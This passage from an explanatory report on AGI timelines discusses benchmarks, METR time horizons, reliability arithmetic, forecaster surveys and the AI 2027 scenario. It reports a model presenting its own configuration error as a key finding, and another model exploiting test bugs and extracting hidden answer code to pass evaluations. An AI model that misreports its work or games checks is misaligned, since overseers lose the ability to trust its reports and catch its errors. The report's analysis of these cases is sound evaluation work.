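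### Proofs and ordinary work

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He and Claude had found it together, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It was too long for anyone to read, but Lean's community certified it as correct the next day.

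Few people expected AI to solve major open math problems this soon. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems (seven famous questions, including the Riemann hypothesis, each with a $1 million reward) in about 2054. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, and by October AI had solved hundreds of less famous open problems.

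Mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded, at almost no cost and as often as the developer likes. Most paid work cannot be checked this way. FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, comes closer to ordinary work by grading whether a software project's maintainer would accept an AI-written change. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the best result in Anthropic's launch comparison. On AutomationBench, another test of realistic work, GPT-6 Astra scored the 41.4% mentioned earlier, although OpenAI reported 98% for the same model on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

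These scores alone are weak evidence of a gap. Benchmark designers choose how hard to make their tests, so 41% on one and 98% on another might only mean that the first is newer or harder. A better comparison needs a fixed human standard, and Epoch AI has built one from its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six leading models tasks that Epoch's employees do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the output by the criteria they apply to human colleagues. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model.

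Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%. They may have met the easier criteria and missed the hard ones, so the score doesn't mean they are 65% of the way to automation. If a person had submitted any of this work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite being given many samples of Epoch's house style, while a human designer produced a clean one.

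Astra made a more revealing mistake in a pilot experiment. It set the limit on the tested models' output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. No automatic check on the code would have caught this, because the code worked as Astra had specified, but a competent colleague would have asked why so many answers were blank.

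A month later Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, and none met the employee standard, including the two that now share the index record. One organisation's tasks are a narrow sample, and a research group that studies AI may be a demanding employer, but this is the right kind of test.

Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, is more impressed. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines AGI as matching most human experts on most of the intellectual work that people do on computers, and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. Mollick asked it for the most impressive thing he could share with his readers, and in one attempt it made a finished video with a twist ending that he judged to be near human-expert level. A request like that has no answer key, so the result is some evidence that the gains are spreading. Mollick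 also says that AI still falls well behind people on important parts of many tasks, and that the gaps are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors. His definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

Mollick and Hong mostly agree about the facts. A model can do most parts of most tasks at an expert's level and still complete very few tasks to an employer's standard, if it gets one part of each task wrong.

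The index is a poor guide to any of this. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks often stick to tasks that are easy to grade, and a composite of benchmarks has the same bias. An average also obscures differences between easily graded subjects. Lee found that when Astra led the overall index at 166, it scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

### What would show that the gap is closing

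Present methods could close the gap in two ways. Skill at checkable problems may carry over to other work, as it did to some extent with OpenAI's o1, which was better at legal reasoning as well as mathematics. Developers may also make more work checkable, for instance by writing detailed marking criteria and having another model apply them. This second approach is risky because a model trained hard against a set of criteria may learn to satisfy them without doing good work. The conservative pathway covers the case where neither approach works.

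The clearest sign of success would be whole tasks moving from "needs fixing" to "acceptable". This has happened once at Epoch, where Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

Removing the task also makes the headline score misleading. If evaluators drop each task once AI can do it, the average on the remaining tasks could stay at 65% for years while AI takes over most of the job. The figure to track is the share of the original tasks, including those since removed, that AI completes to the full standard.

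A reader could set the threshold at AI acceptably completing half of the tasks on that list by the end of 2028. Extending Epoch's line to that date puts the index at about 198. If the index is near 198 by then and AI still completes almost none of the tasks acceptably, the second precondition is in serious doubt, no matter how many conjectures AI has resolved. If AI completes half of them with the index well below the line, the gains are spreading faster than the index suggests. As before, the exact numbers are illustrative.

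Another useful measure is how long open-ended skills, such as judgement about code, lag behind skills that are easier to check, such as mathematics. On FrontierMath, AI took about nine months to go from 40% to 94%. The score on FrontierCode 2.0 was 49% in November 2026. If it passes 90% by late 2027, and models do as well on new projects that no developer could have trained them for, judgement about code will have followed mathematics by about a year. A score still in the 60s at the end of 2028 would suggest that hard proofs and mergeable code require different abilities, and that progress in mathematics is a poor predictor of progress in coding.

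### Where forecasters put the middle

The most careful recent survey is the eighth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and produced the 2050 median given earlier. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a system counts only if it is commercially available and clears the bar described earlier in *every* mainly non-physical occupation separately. The question was when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

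The 2050 figure is also conditional. The median expert thinks there is an 80% chance that the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. The dates assume that this happens, with a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60%, so AGI becomes more likely than not only in the late 2050s. The accelerated and central bands together get about a fifth of the probability. These estimates are rough because they combine medians that may come from different people. The panel's superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) also put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047.

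The panel gave these late dates even though it expects AI to have a large impact. It rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by Nate Silver, in which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 9 or 10. That is well above the 20% chance of AGI by 2039 implied by their other answers, so some of them apparently expect AI to matter as much as agriculture without being better than top professionals at every desk job. Superforecasters who took part in both the first wave, in summer 2025, and this one raised their average rating from 7.50 to 7.89.

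Surveys of AI researchers are less stable. The 2047 median for HLMI comes from answers given in 2023, and Sarma and colleagues note that it was 13 years earlier than the median from a survey one year before. Over the same period, the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Rewording a question without changing the definition can shift the answer by another 10 to 15 years. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 were 28 years too late on mathematics, which suggests at least some of their other dates are also too late. That error is weaker evidence about their dates for open-ended work, where AI has surprised people less.

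Metaculus is the main source for a date in the 2030s. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) recorded its early 2026 medians as February 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and July 2033 for the stricter question. Sarma and colleagues add that models based on computing power also centre on the 2030s.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Median | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | Superhuman AI Researcher, a milestone before AGI | 2027 | Accelerated |
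| Metaculus, early 2026 (*Futures of Intelligence*) | Weakly general AI | 2028 | Accelerated |
| Metaculus, early 2026 (*Futures of Intelligence*) | General AI | 2033 | Central |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI better than top-decile professionals in every desk job | 2047, if before 2100 | Extended |
| AI researchers, 2023 (Sarma and colleagues) | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 | Extended |
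| Expert panel, spring 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Same as for the superforecasters | 2050, if before 2100 | Conservative |
| AI researchers, 2023 (Sarma and colleagues) | Full automation of labour | 2116 | Conservative |

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the source of the first row, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect automated researchers good enough to replace a company's human researchers at some point in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. The 2030s are late compared with their forecasts but early compared with the expert panel's. "Central" names a date band, which may or may not be the middle of the probability distribution, depending on whose distribution the reader uses.

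Most of the rows also predate the second half of 2026. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked fifteen forecasts, most by individuals and one by the Metaculus community, using roughly the same definition throughout: AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Most forecasts moved earlier between 2023 and 2025, and several, including Metaculus's, then moved later. All those updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier again. The article guesses the direction of the next update and treats that as a reason to revise immediately, because forecasters who expect to change their estimates should already have done so.

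The agreement among forecasters who updated in early 2026 is weaker evidence than it seems. The article covers only those who have published precise AGI dates at least twice, and they probably take early AGI more seriously than most people do. The expert panel is broader, but nobody has asked it about AI that can do most cognitive work at the level of skilled people. Its median for that easier milestone could fall in the 2030s or only move into the 2040s.

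## How reliable AI must be to work alone

The models Epoch AI tested on its own staff's work did most parts of most tasks well, but a colleague would still have had to check and fix the results. An autonomous system works through a whole task without a person checking or correcting the steps, so it has to get the whole task right or notice that it hasn't. Autonomy therefore depends on reliability, which is how consistently a system succeeds across repeated tries and small variations of a task. The central pathway requires autonomy and reliability to catch up with raw skill during the 2030s, and the accelerated pathway requires this sooner.

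### How errors compound

If a task has 100 steps, one wrong step ruins the result, and errors occur independently, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish the task correctly 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). At 99.9% per step, it will do so 90% of the time. On a task of 1,000 steps, a system with 99.9% accuracy per step will succeed 37% of the time, so a task ten times as long needs an error rate about ten times lower to have the same chance of success.

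A system can also get from 37% to 90% by fixing its own mistakes. If it still gets 1% of steps wrong but fixes nine in ten of those errors before they do damage, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, the same as if it had been 99.9% accurate.

Programming suits this kind of repair because a crash reveals the mistake. The blank answers that GPT-6 Astra misread in Epoch's pilot experiment gave no such warning. An agent will probably repair more of its errors where a computer can check the work than where a person has to judge it. Checking also works badly if the checker shares the worker's blind spot. A model that miscounts the objects in a picture may well miscount them again on a second look.

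Real tasks don't fit the assumptions very well. Many wrong steps do no harm, while an early misunderstanding can spoil everything that follows. The arithmetic helps show how sensitive long tasks are to small error rates, but it can't predict how often a particular agent will succeed.

### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR expresses an AI's ability as a time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the AI completes at a stated success rate.

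METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced the version in use for most of 2026, which has 228 tasks. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The tasks take people from about a second to more than 20 hours, and each is self-contained, with a result that a computer can score. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Where it has no successful attempt to use, it estimates the time.

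The AI then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the formula gives a 50% success rate), and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, where the formula gives an 80% success rate, is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If the curve is shallow, the 80% horizon is far shorter than the 50% one.

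Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which METR (2026) used to examine its own modelling choices, had a 50% horizon of just under 12 hours. METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. For someone who can tolerate one failure in five, suitable tasks are therefore about a tenth as long as the 50% horizon.

People also often misread the time horizon as how long an AI can run by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it does not measure this, since agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. A series of short problems also does not count as one long task, so solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

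A model can succeed consistently on some tasks at its 50% horizon and fail consistently on others. When GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer with a task from the first group could have relied on GPT-5, even though its average success rate at that length was only about half.

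Horizons differ even more between fields. In January, one of the method's main developers reported for METR (2026) that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

### The latest values and how far to trust them

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, contains METR's newest measurements, which come from an enlarged suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks that models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

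That is faster than the long-run trend. Time Horizon 1.1 gave a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, so 3.6 months (about 110 days) falls between the two more recent estimates. This pace is also faster than some well-informed people expected. In January, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was a 50% horizon of 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was about 40 hours. By March, she considered her software forecasts much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

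The doubling time is more trustworthy than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, including the uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* also criticises the human sample as exceedingly small and biased.

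Long tasks are the hardest to measure. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. METR found that about 80% of its estimated times fall within a factor of four of the true length. The estimates for the longest tasks are probably too high, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. In early March the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra noted. In May METR warned that it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that suite. The enlarged suite should help, although many of its longest tasks presumably rely on estimated times too.

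Equal multiples of time may not be equal steps in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This could account for some of the fast growth after 2023, when leading models were crossing that range, but not for later growth, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already reached about an hour in early 2025. Going from there to a working week in 21 months takes a little over five doublings, or one roughly every four months.

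Cheating is also a problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. On one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. The problem extends to other models, since reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

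When an agent works unsupervised, cheating is worse than ordinary failure. A failed test at least reveals the problem, but an agent that cheats to pass has defeated the check that was supposed to catch nine errors in ten.

The working-week figure also measures success on work that a computer can score. METR's update included tasks that call for judgement, such as designing a new AI evaluation for its researchers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

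### From half the time to nearly always

Few employers would leave a worker alone who failed half the time, so it would be useful to convert a 50% horizon into a horizon for 99%. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a very simple way of doing this. In Ord (2025), *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. This is the compounding arithmetic again, with minutes of human work as the steps. Success then decays the way a radioactive element does, and the 50% horizon H is the half-life:

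P(success) = 0.5^(t/H)

An agent with H = 24 hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human 24 hours of continuous work. Its chance of failure is about 1 in 2,000 for each minute of human work. Its 80% horizon is the length t at which 0.5^(t/24) = 0.8, which is about 7.7 hours. Its 99% horizon is only about 21 minutes, even though 99% reliability is a fairly modest standard.

A constant failure rate would make the 50% horizon 3.1 times the 80% horizon, but the measured ratio is about 10 for Opus 4.6 and about 5.5 for GPT-5. The GPT-5 ratio is based on a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which tdo (2025) quoted in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Noise in the task lengths inflates these ratios because it tends to push the 80% horizon down. METR's rough correction for noise lowers the Opus 4.6 ratio to about 6, still nearly twice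 what a constant failure rate would produce.

The statistical model errs mainly on short tasks, where agents fail more often than it predicts. METR showed how much these failures matter by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. The fitted 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, because the fitted curve became steeper.

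Ord has since withdrawn the assumption. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a reanalysis in which the failure rate falls as the task proceeds. One way to write this is

P(success) = 0.5^((t/H)^k)

where k = 1 gives the constant rate and a smaller k means that failures come disproportionately early. AI agents cluster around k = 0.6, with little change as models have improved. The table compares the two versions for an agent with a 24-hour horizon.

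| Success rate | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| 80% | 7.7 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 90% | 3.6 hours | 1 hour |
| 99% | 21 minutes | 1.2 minutes |

On tasks longer than the horizon, the falling rate predicts a higher success rate than the constant rate does. For a 240-hour task, it predicts about 6%, compared with 0.1% for the constant rate.

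An agent's failure rate might fall during a task because an agent that gets through the opening steps has understood the task and will probably finish it. The rate would also fall if tasks of the same length differed in difficulty, because the long tasks that agents complete would mostly be ones that suit them. GPT-5 always passed some tasks and always failed others, which suggests the second explanation. If that is right, a few dozen trials on the actual job will be more informative than any general curve.

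Nobody knows what the real 99% horizons are. Ord says METR's curve and the falling-rate curve fit the data about equally well, yet in his comparison their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, and its January post estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, almost all of them free of faults. So many tasks are probably needed because a system that fails 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

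These gaps are less of a problem for short timelines than their size suggests. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates and expects the same at higher levels of reliability. If so, the ratio between the horizons stays constant, and because they grow exponentially, the higher-reliability horizon lags by a constant amount of time. At 3.6 months per doubling, a tenfold gap takes about a year to close. Even the 1.2-minute figure, a gap of more than a thousandfold, is about ten doublings, or three years. A three-year delay fits comfortably into the central pathway but is a serious problem for the accelerated one. This calculation assumes that the trend continues, and it covers only the kinds of task METR can score.

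### Humanity's First Exam

Time horizons mix the difficulty of a task with the consistency of the system doing it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Google, separates the two by using easy questions. The team tested 18 models on 544 questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family tests the same skill, but the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of the picture may change between questions.

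The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also applied a stricter standard, which credits a model for a family of questions only if it answers each of the family's four versions correctly on all four tries. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92%. Each of the five gave at least one correct answer in every family, so their failures weren't due to a lack of ability.

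The five models answered correctly on 96.9% of attempts on average. If attempts were independent, the models would get a question right sixteen times in a row only 60% of the time. They did so 86% of the time because their errors cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's errors clustered the most. It answered 97.8% of questions correctly on one try and 97.9% when it needed only one success in four tries, so it almost never got a question right after getting it wrong.

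When errors cluster, they compound less across tasks because most tasks contain no problem that the model consistently gets wrong. But clustering also makes self-correction harder. If a model makes the same mistake every time, running it again or taking a majority vote won't help. A different model may not help either. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while nearly all of their answers to the other three versions were correct. Teams of agents that check one another's work on long projects face this problem too.

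More thinking helps on some subjects. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went from 55% to 98% on the mathematical and algorithmic families when it switched from low to high reasoning effort, but only from 67% to 70% on the visual ones. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers across the 18 models. The results also differ from the usual rankings. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of overall capability, but Fable 5.2 scored 74% here and came ninth. (Counting its refusals and other non-answers as correct would raise that to 77%.)

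These error rates overstate how often the models would err in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. The models also had no tools, and a model that could crop and enlarge a picture might well do better. On the other hand, a single question is much simpler than a job. Scores are rising quickly. Fable 5.2 scored 74%, up from 50% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

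Agents that carry out whole workflows have improved less evenly. Kelly and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor and others, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which measured agents' consistency from run to run and their robustness to small changes in the task. On several benchmarks, both had improved more slowly than accuracy. This is the most direct evidence against the hope that reliability will improve automatically with skill. It seems at odds with METR's finding that the 50% and 80% horizons rise together, but the two don't strictly conflict. An 80% horizon can rise because the agent now always passes tasks it used to fail, even if it is no more consistent on tasks at the edge of its ability.

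### Deciding whether a system can work alone

How reliable AI must be to work alone depends on the job. METR's January post says that some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is above 98%, particularly where errors are damaging and hard to spot, while for others 50% is enough. The following procedure gives the level needed for a given job.

1. Measure the error rate, e, on cases from the job itself, including the unusual ones. Use the exact model and settings intended for the work. GPT-6.2 Astra's 92% on Humanity's First Exam dropped to 74% at low reasoning effort.
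2. Estimate d, the share of errors that something other than a human reviewer will catch before they do harm.
3. Estimate L, the cost of an error that gets through. If somebody can undo the error later, L is the cost of finding and undoing it plus any damage in the meantime. If nobody can, L is the full loss.
4. Estimate c, the cost of having a person review one piece of work.
5. Compare c with the expected loss from leaving out the review, which is e × (1 − d) × L. If the loss is smaller than c, the system can work alone.

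The last step holds only if human reviewers catch every remaining error. If they catch only 80%, review is worth only 80% of the expected loss. Expected loss is also the wrong guide when a single error could kill someone or bankrupt the firm. It is better then to set a maximum acceptable chance of the disaster first and reject any system that exceeds it, however much money it saves.

An agent that spends the night trying to make a program run faster has a forgiving job. Automated tests check that the program still gives the right answers, and the engineers can restore the old version at any time. Paying invoices from new suppliers is an unforgiving job because the money usually can't be recovered once it has been sent. All the figures below are invented for illustration.

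| | Speeding up a program | Paying new suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (e) | 50% | 1% |
| Errors caught in time (d) | 95% | 50% |
| Can someone undo a missed error? | Yes, easily | Rarely |
| Cost of a missed error (L) | $200 | $20,000 |
| Cost of human review (c) | $60 | $10 |
| Expected loss without review | $5 | $100 |
| Decision | Work alone | Review every payment |

The programming agent can work alone even though it fails half the time. Even if it always failed, the expected loss would be only $10 per attempt, so reviewing its work would never save money. The payments agent succeeds 99% of the time, but it would need an error rate below 0.1% to work without review. To be reasonably confident that it had reached that level, the firm would have to see it handle about 3,000 varied invoices without a mistake, for instance by running it alongside a clerk before giving it access to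 the account.

The catch rate, d, is the number most likely to be wrong. If the programming agent learns to game the tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's evaluation, d might drop from 95% to 50%. The expected loss would then rise to $50, only just below the cost of review. Keeping some tests where the agent can't access them is a sensible precaution.

An agent's error rate on payments can change because fraudsters choose the inputs. Errors that cluster on particular questions are harmless if those questions rarely come up, but a fraudster who finds a type of invoice that the agent always misreads can send it every week to every firm that uses the same model.

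Human work doesn't fall in proportion to an AI's error rate. METR warns in its post that an AI that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more work. As a firm's agent takes on harder cases, the remaining reviews may need a specialist, which would raise c above $10.

### People are unreliable too

One objection is that employers already let fallible people work alone. People were right 90.8% of the time on the original version of each question in Humanity's First Exam, below the best models' single-try scores. METR cites some research on human reliability suggesting that people fail even trivial tasks about once in 100 to 200 tries. METR's method arguably also overstates human performance, because it measures task lengths only from people's successful attempts. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts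 would raise AI time horizons by 28% to 47%.

The objection is right that perfection is the wrong standard. If a system makes fewer and less serious mistakes than the person who would otherwise do the job, its remaining mistakes are no reason to keep it from doing that job. Anyone who requires 99.9% reliability from an AI but accepts 99% from a clerk should explain why the standards differ.

One good explanation, though, is that people seem to hold up better on very long tasks. In the analysis that Ord accepted, the value of k for people is about 0.37. With the same 24-hour horizon, a person would complete a 240-hour task about 20% of the time, compared with 6% for an AI. Another explanation is that people make different mistakes from one another, which firms have long relied on by having a second person check the work. Copies of one model make the same mistakes, and different models share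 mistakes to a lesser extent. A firm's existing checks may also be designed to catch the wrong errors. In Humanity's First Exam, people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and were good at counting objects, which was hard for models.

The fairest comparison is to give the person the same test. A clerk who gets 1% of new suppliers' invoices wrong also fails the 0.1% threshold, which is a good reason for a firm to require a second signature on such payments. An AI as accurate as the clerk could reasonably take over the clerk's signature, but it shouldn't provide both signatures.

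## The accelerated pathway and AI that does AI research

An AI system that can finish long software projects alone can also work on the software that trains its successor. On the accelerated pathway, this leads to AGI before 2030. AI first takes over coding, then running experiments, and finally choosing what to investigate. Each stage gives the company a better model sooner, and that model shortens the next stage.

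| Link in the chain | Precondition | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up coding | Checking AI's code takes much less time than writing it | Engineers spend the time they save on review and repair |
| AI runs experiments | There is enough computing power to run them | Experiments queue for scarce chips |
| AI chooses research directions | AI can judge which ideas are worth testing, a skill called research taste | AI produces many plausible ideas and few good ones |
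| The gains compound | Each gain speeds up research by more than the remaining problems get harder | Easy ideas run out faster than AI improves |
| Research skill carries over | AI that excels at AI research soon matches people at most other cognitive work | Other work needs data or feedback that AI companies don't have |

Coding is the step that is furthest along. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. On the next two steps, Anthropic says Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose the goal.

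The fourth link is easy to overlook. Suppose the first round of improvement takes 12 months, and each round makes the company 25% faster. If every round needs the same amount of work, the second takes 9.6 months, and ten rounds take about four and a half years instead of ten. But if each round needs 30% more work than the last, each takes 4% longer than the last (1.3/1.25 = 1.04). AI could then do much of the research without progress accelerating.

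### The story in AI 2027

The fullest narrative of the chain is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote one period at a time, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from over 100 people. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In mid-2025, AI agents bungle everyday errands, while specialised coding agents start to save programmers hours or even days. OpenBrain then builds the world's biggest data centres and trains Agent-1 with 200 times as much computation as GPT-4.

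By early 2026, Agent-1 is making OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster. In January 2027, Agent-2 raises the pace to three times the original. In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which codes better than any human, but the pace rises only to about four times the original because Agent-3 still has poor research taste. Agent-4 arrives in September and is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, and makes roughly a year of algorithmic progress every week. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending.

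When they published, the forecasters thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their medians were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who rewrote the story's text, suggested treating it as roughly an 80th-percentile-fast scenario. The scenario is most useful for its order of events, in which automating coding gives a modest gain first and automating research taste gives a huge one later.

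### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project has also turned the chain into a simulation, the AI Futures Model. Its main quantity is effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by software efficiency. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the coding and gives it better research taste. Both speed up software research, which raises effective compute again. The August 2026 version accounts for the time needed to train a new model with each improvement, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

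The simulation tracks three milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, reached when AI coding is worth more to a company than its human programmers. The second is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), reached when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The third is the expert-level TED-AI, the only one of the three that would count as AGI here.

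It is hard to decide how capable a model must be to count as an Automated Coder. The project first used METR's time horizons, but it isn't clear what horizon would be long enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a kind of work, so 1x means no speedup.

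A simple version of the uplift method needs only three inputs. It assumes that uplift minus one, the part that AI adds, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x for the Automated Coder:

doublings needed = log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) = log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25

time needed = 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. The table changes one input at a time, except in the last row.

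| Change to the inputs | Doublings needed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift is 4x | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift is 1.2x | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift is 1.04x | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.25 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 10 months | 4.25 | March 2030 |
| Automated Coder needs only 10x | 3.2 | December 2027 |
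| Automated Coder needs 32x | 5.0 | September 2028 |
| Present uplift is 1.2x and doubling time is 10 months | 6.6 | February 2032 |

The uplift needed for the Automated Coder is very uncertain, but changing it doesn't move the date much. Raising it from 20x to 32x, the full simulation's median, adds about four months. The doubling time matters much more, since making it twice as long makes the wait twice as long.

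The doubling time comes mainly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus one therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or about one every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the latest answers, was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo raised it to five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

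They argue that inflated answers wouldn't change the doubling time much unless the inflation had been getting worse. That is reasonable, but the result depends heavily on the small initial uplift estimate. If the true uplift at the start was 1.5x instead of 1.25x, uplift minus one grew sixfold instead of twelvefold, which is one fewer doubling.

A survey outside Anthropic points to slower growth. METR (2026) asked people how much AI tools had changed the value of their work. Respondents estimated 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. The first two figures imply a doubling time of about seven months, which would put the Automated Coder in early 2029. The forecast implies a doubling time of about 20 months, so respondents expected growth to slow sharply.

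The three forecasters also disagreed with one another. Their August medians for the Automated Coder were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland), and Lifland's 90th percentile was 2070. So even a group known for short timelines put a lot of probability outside the accelerated band.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

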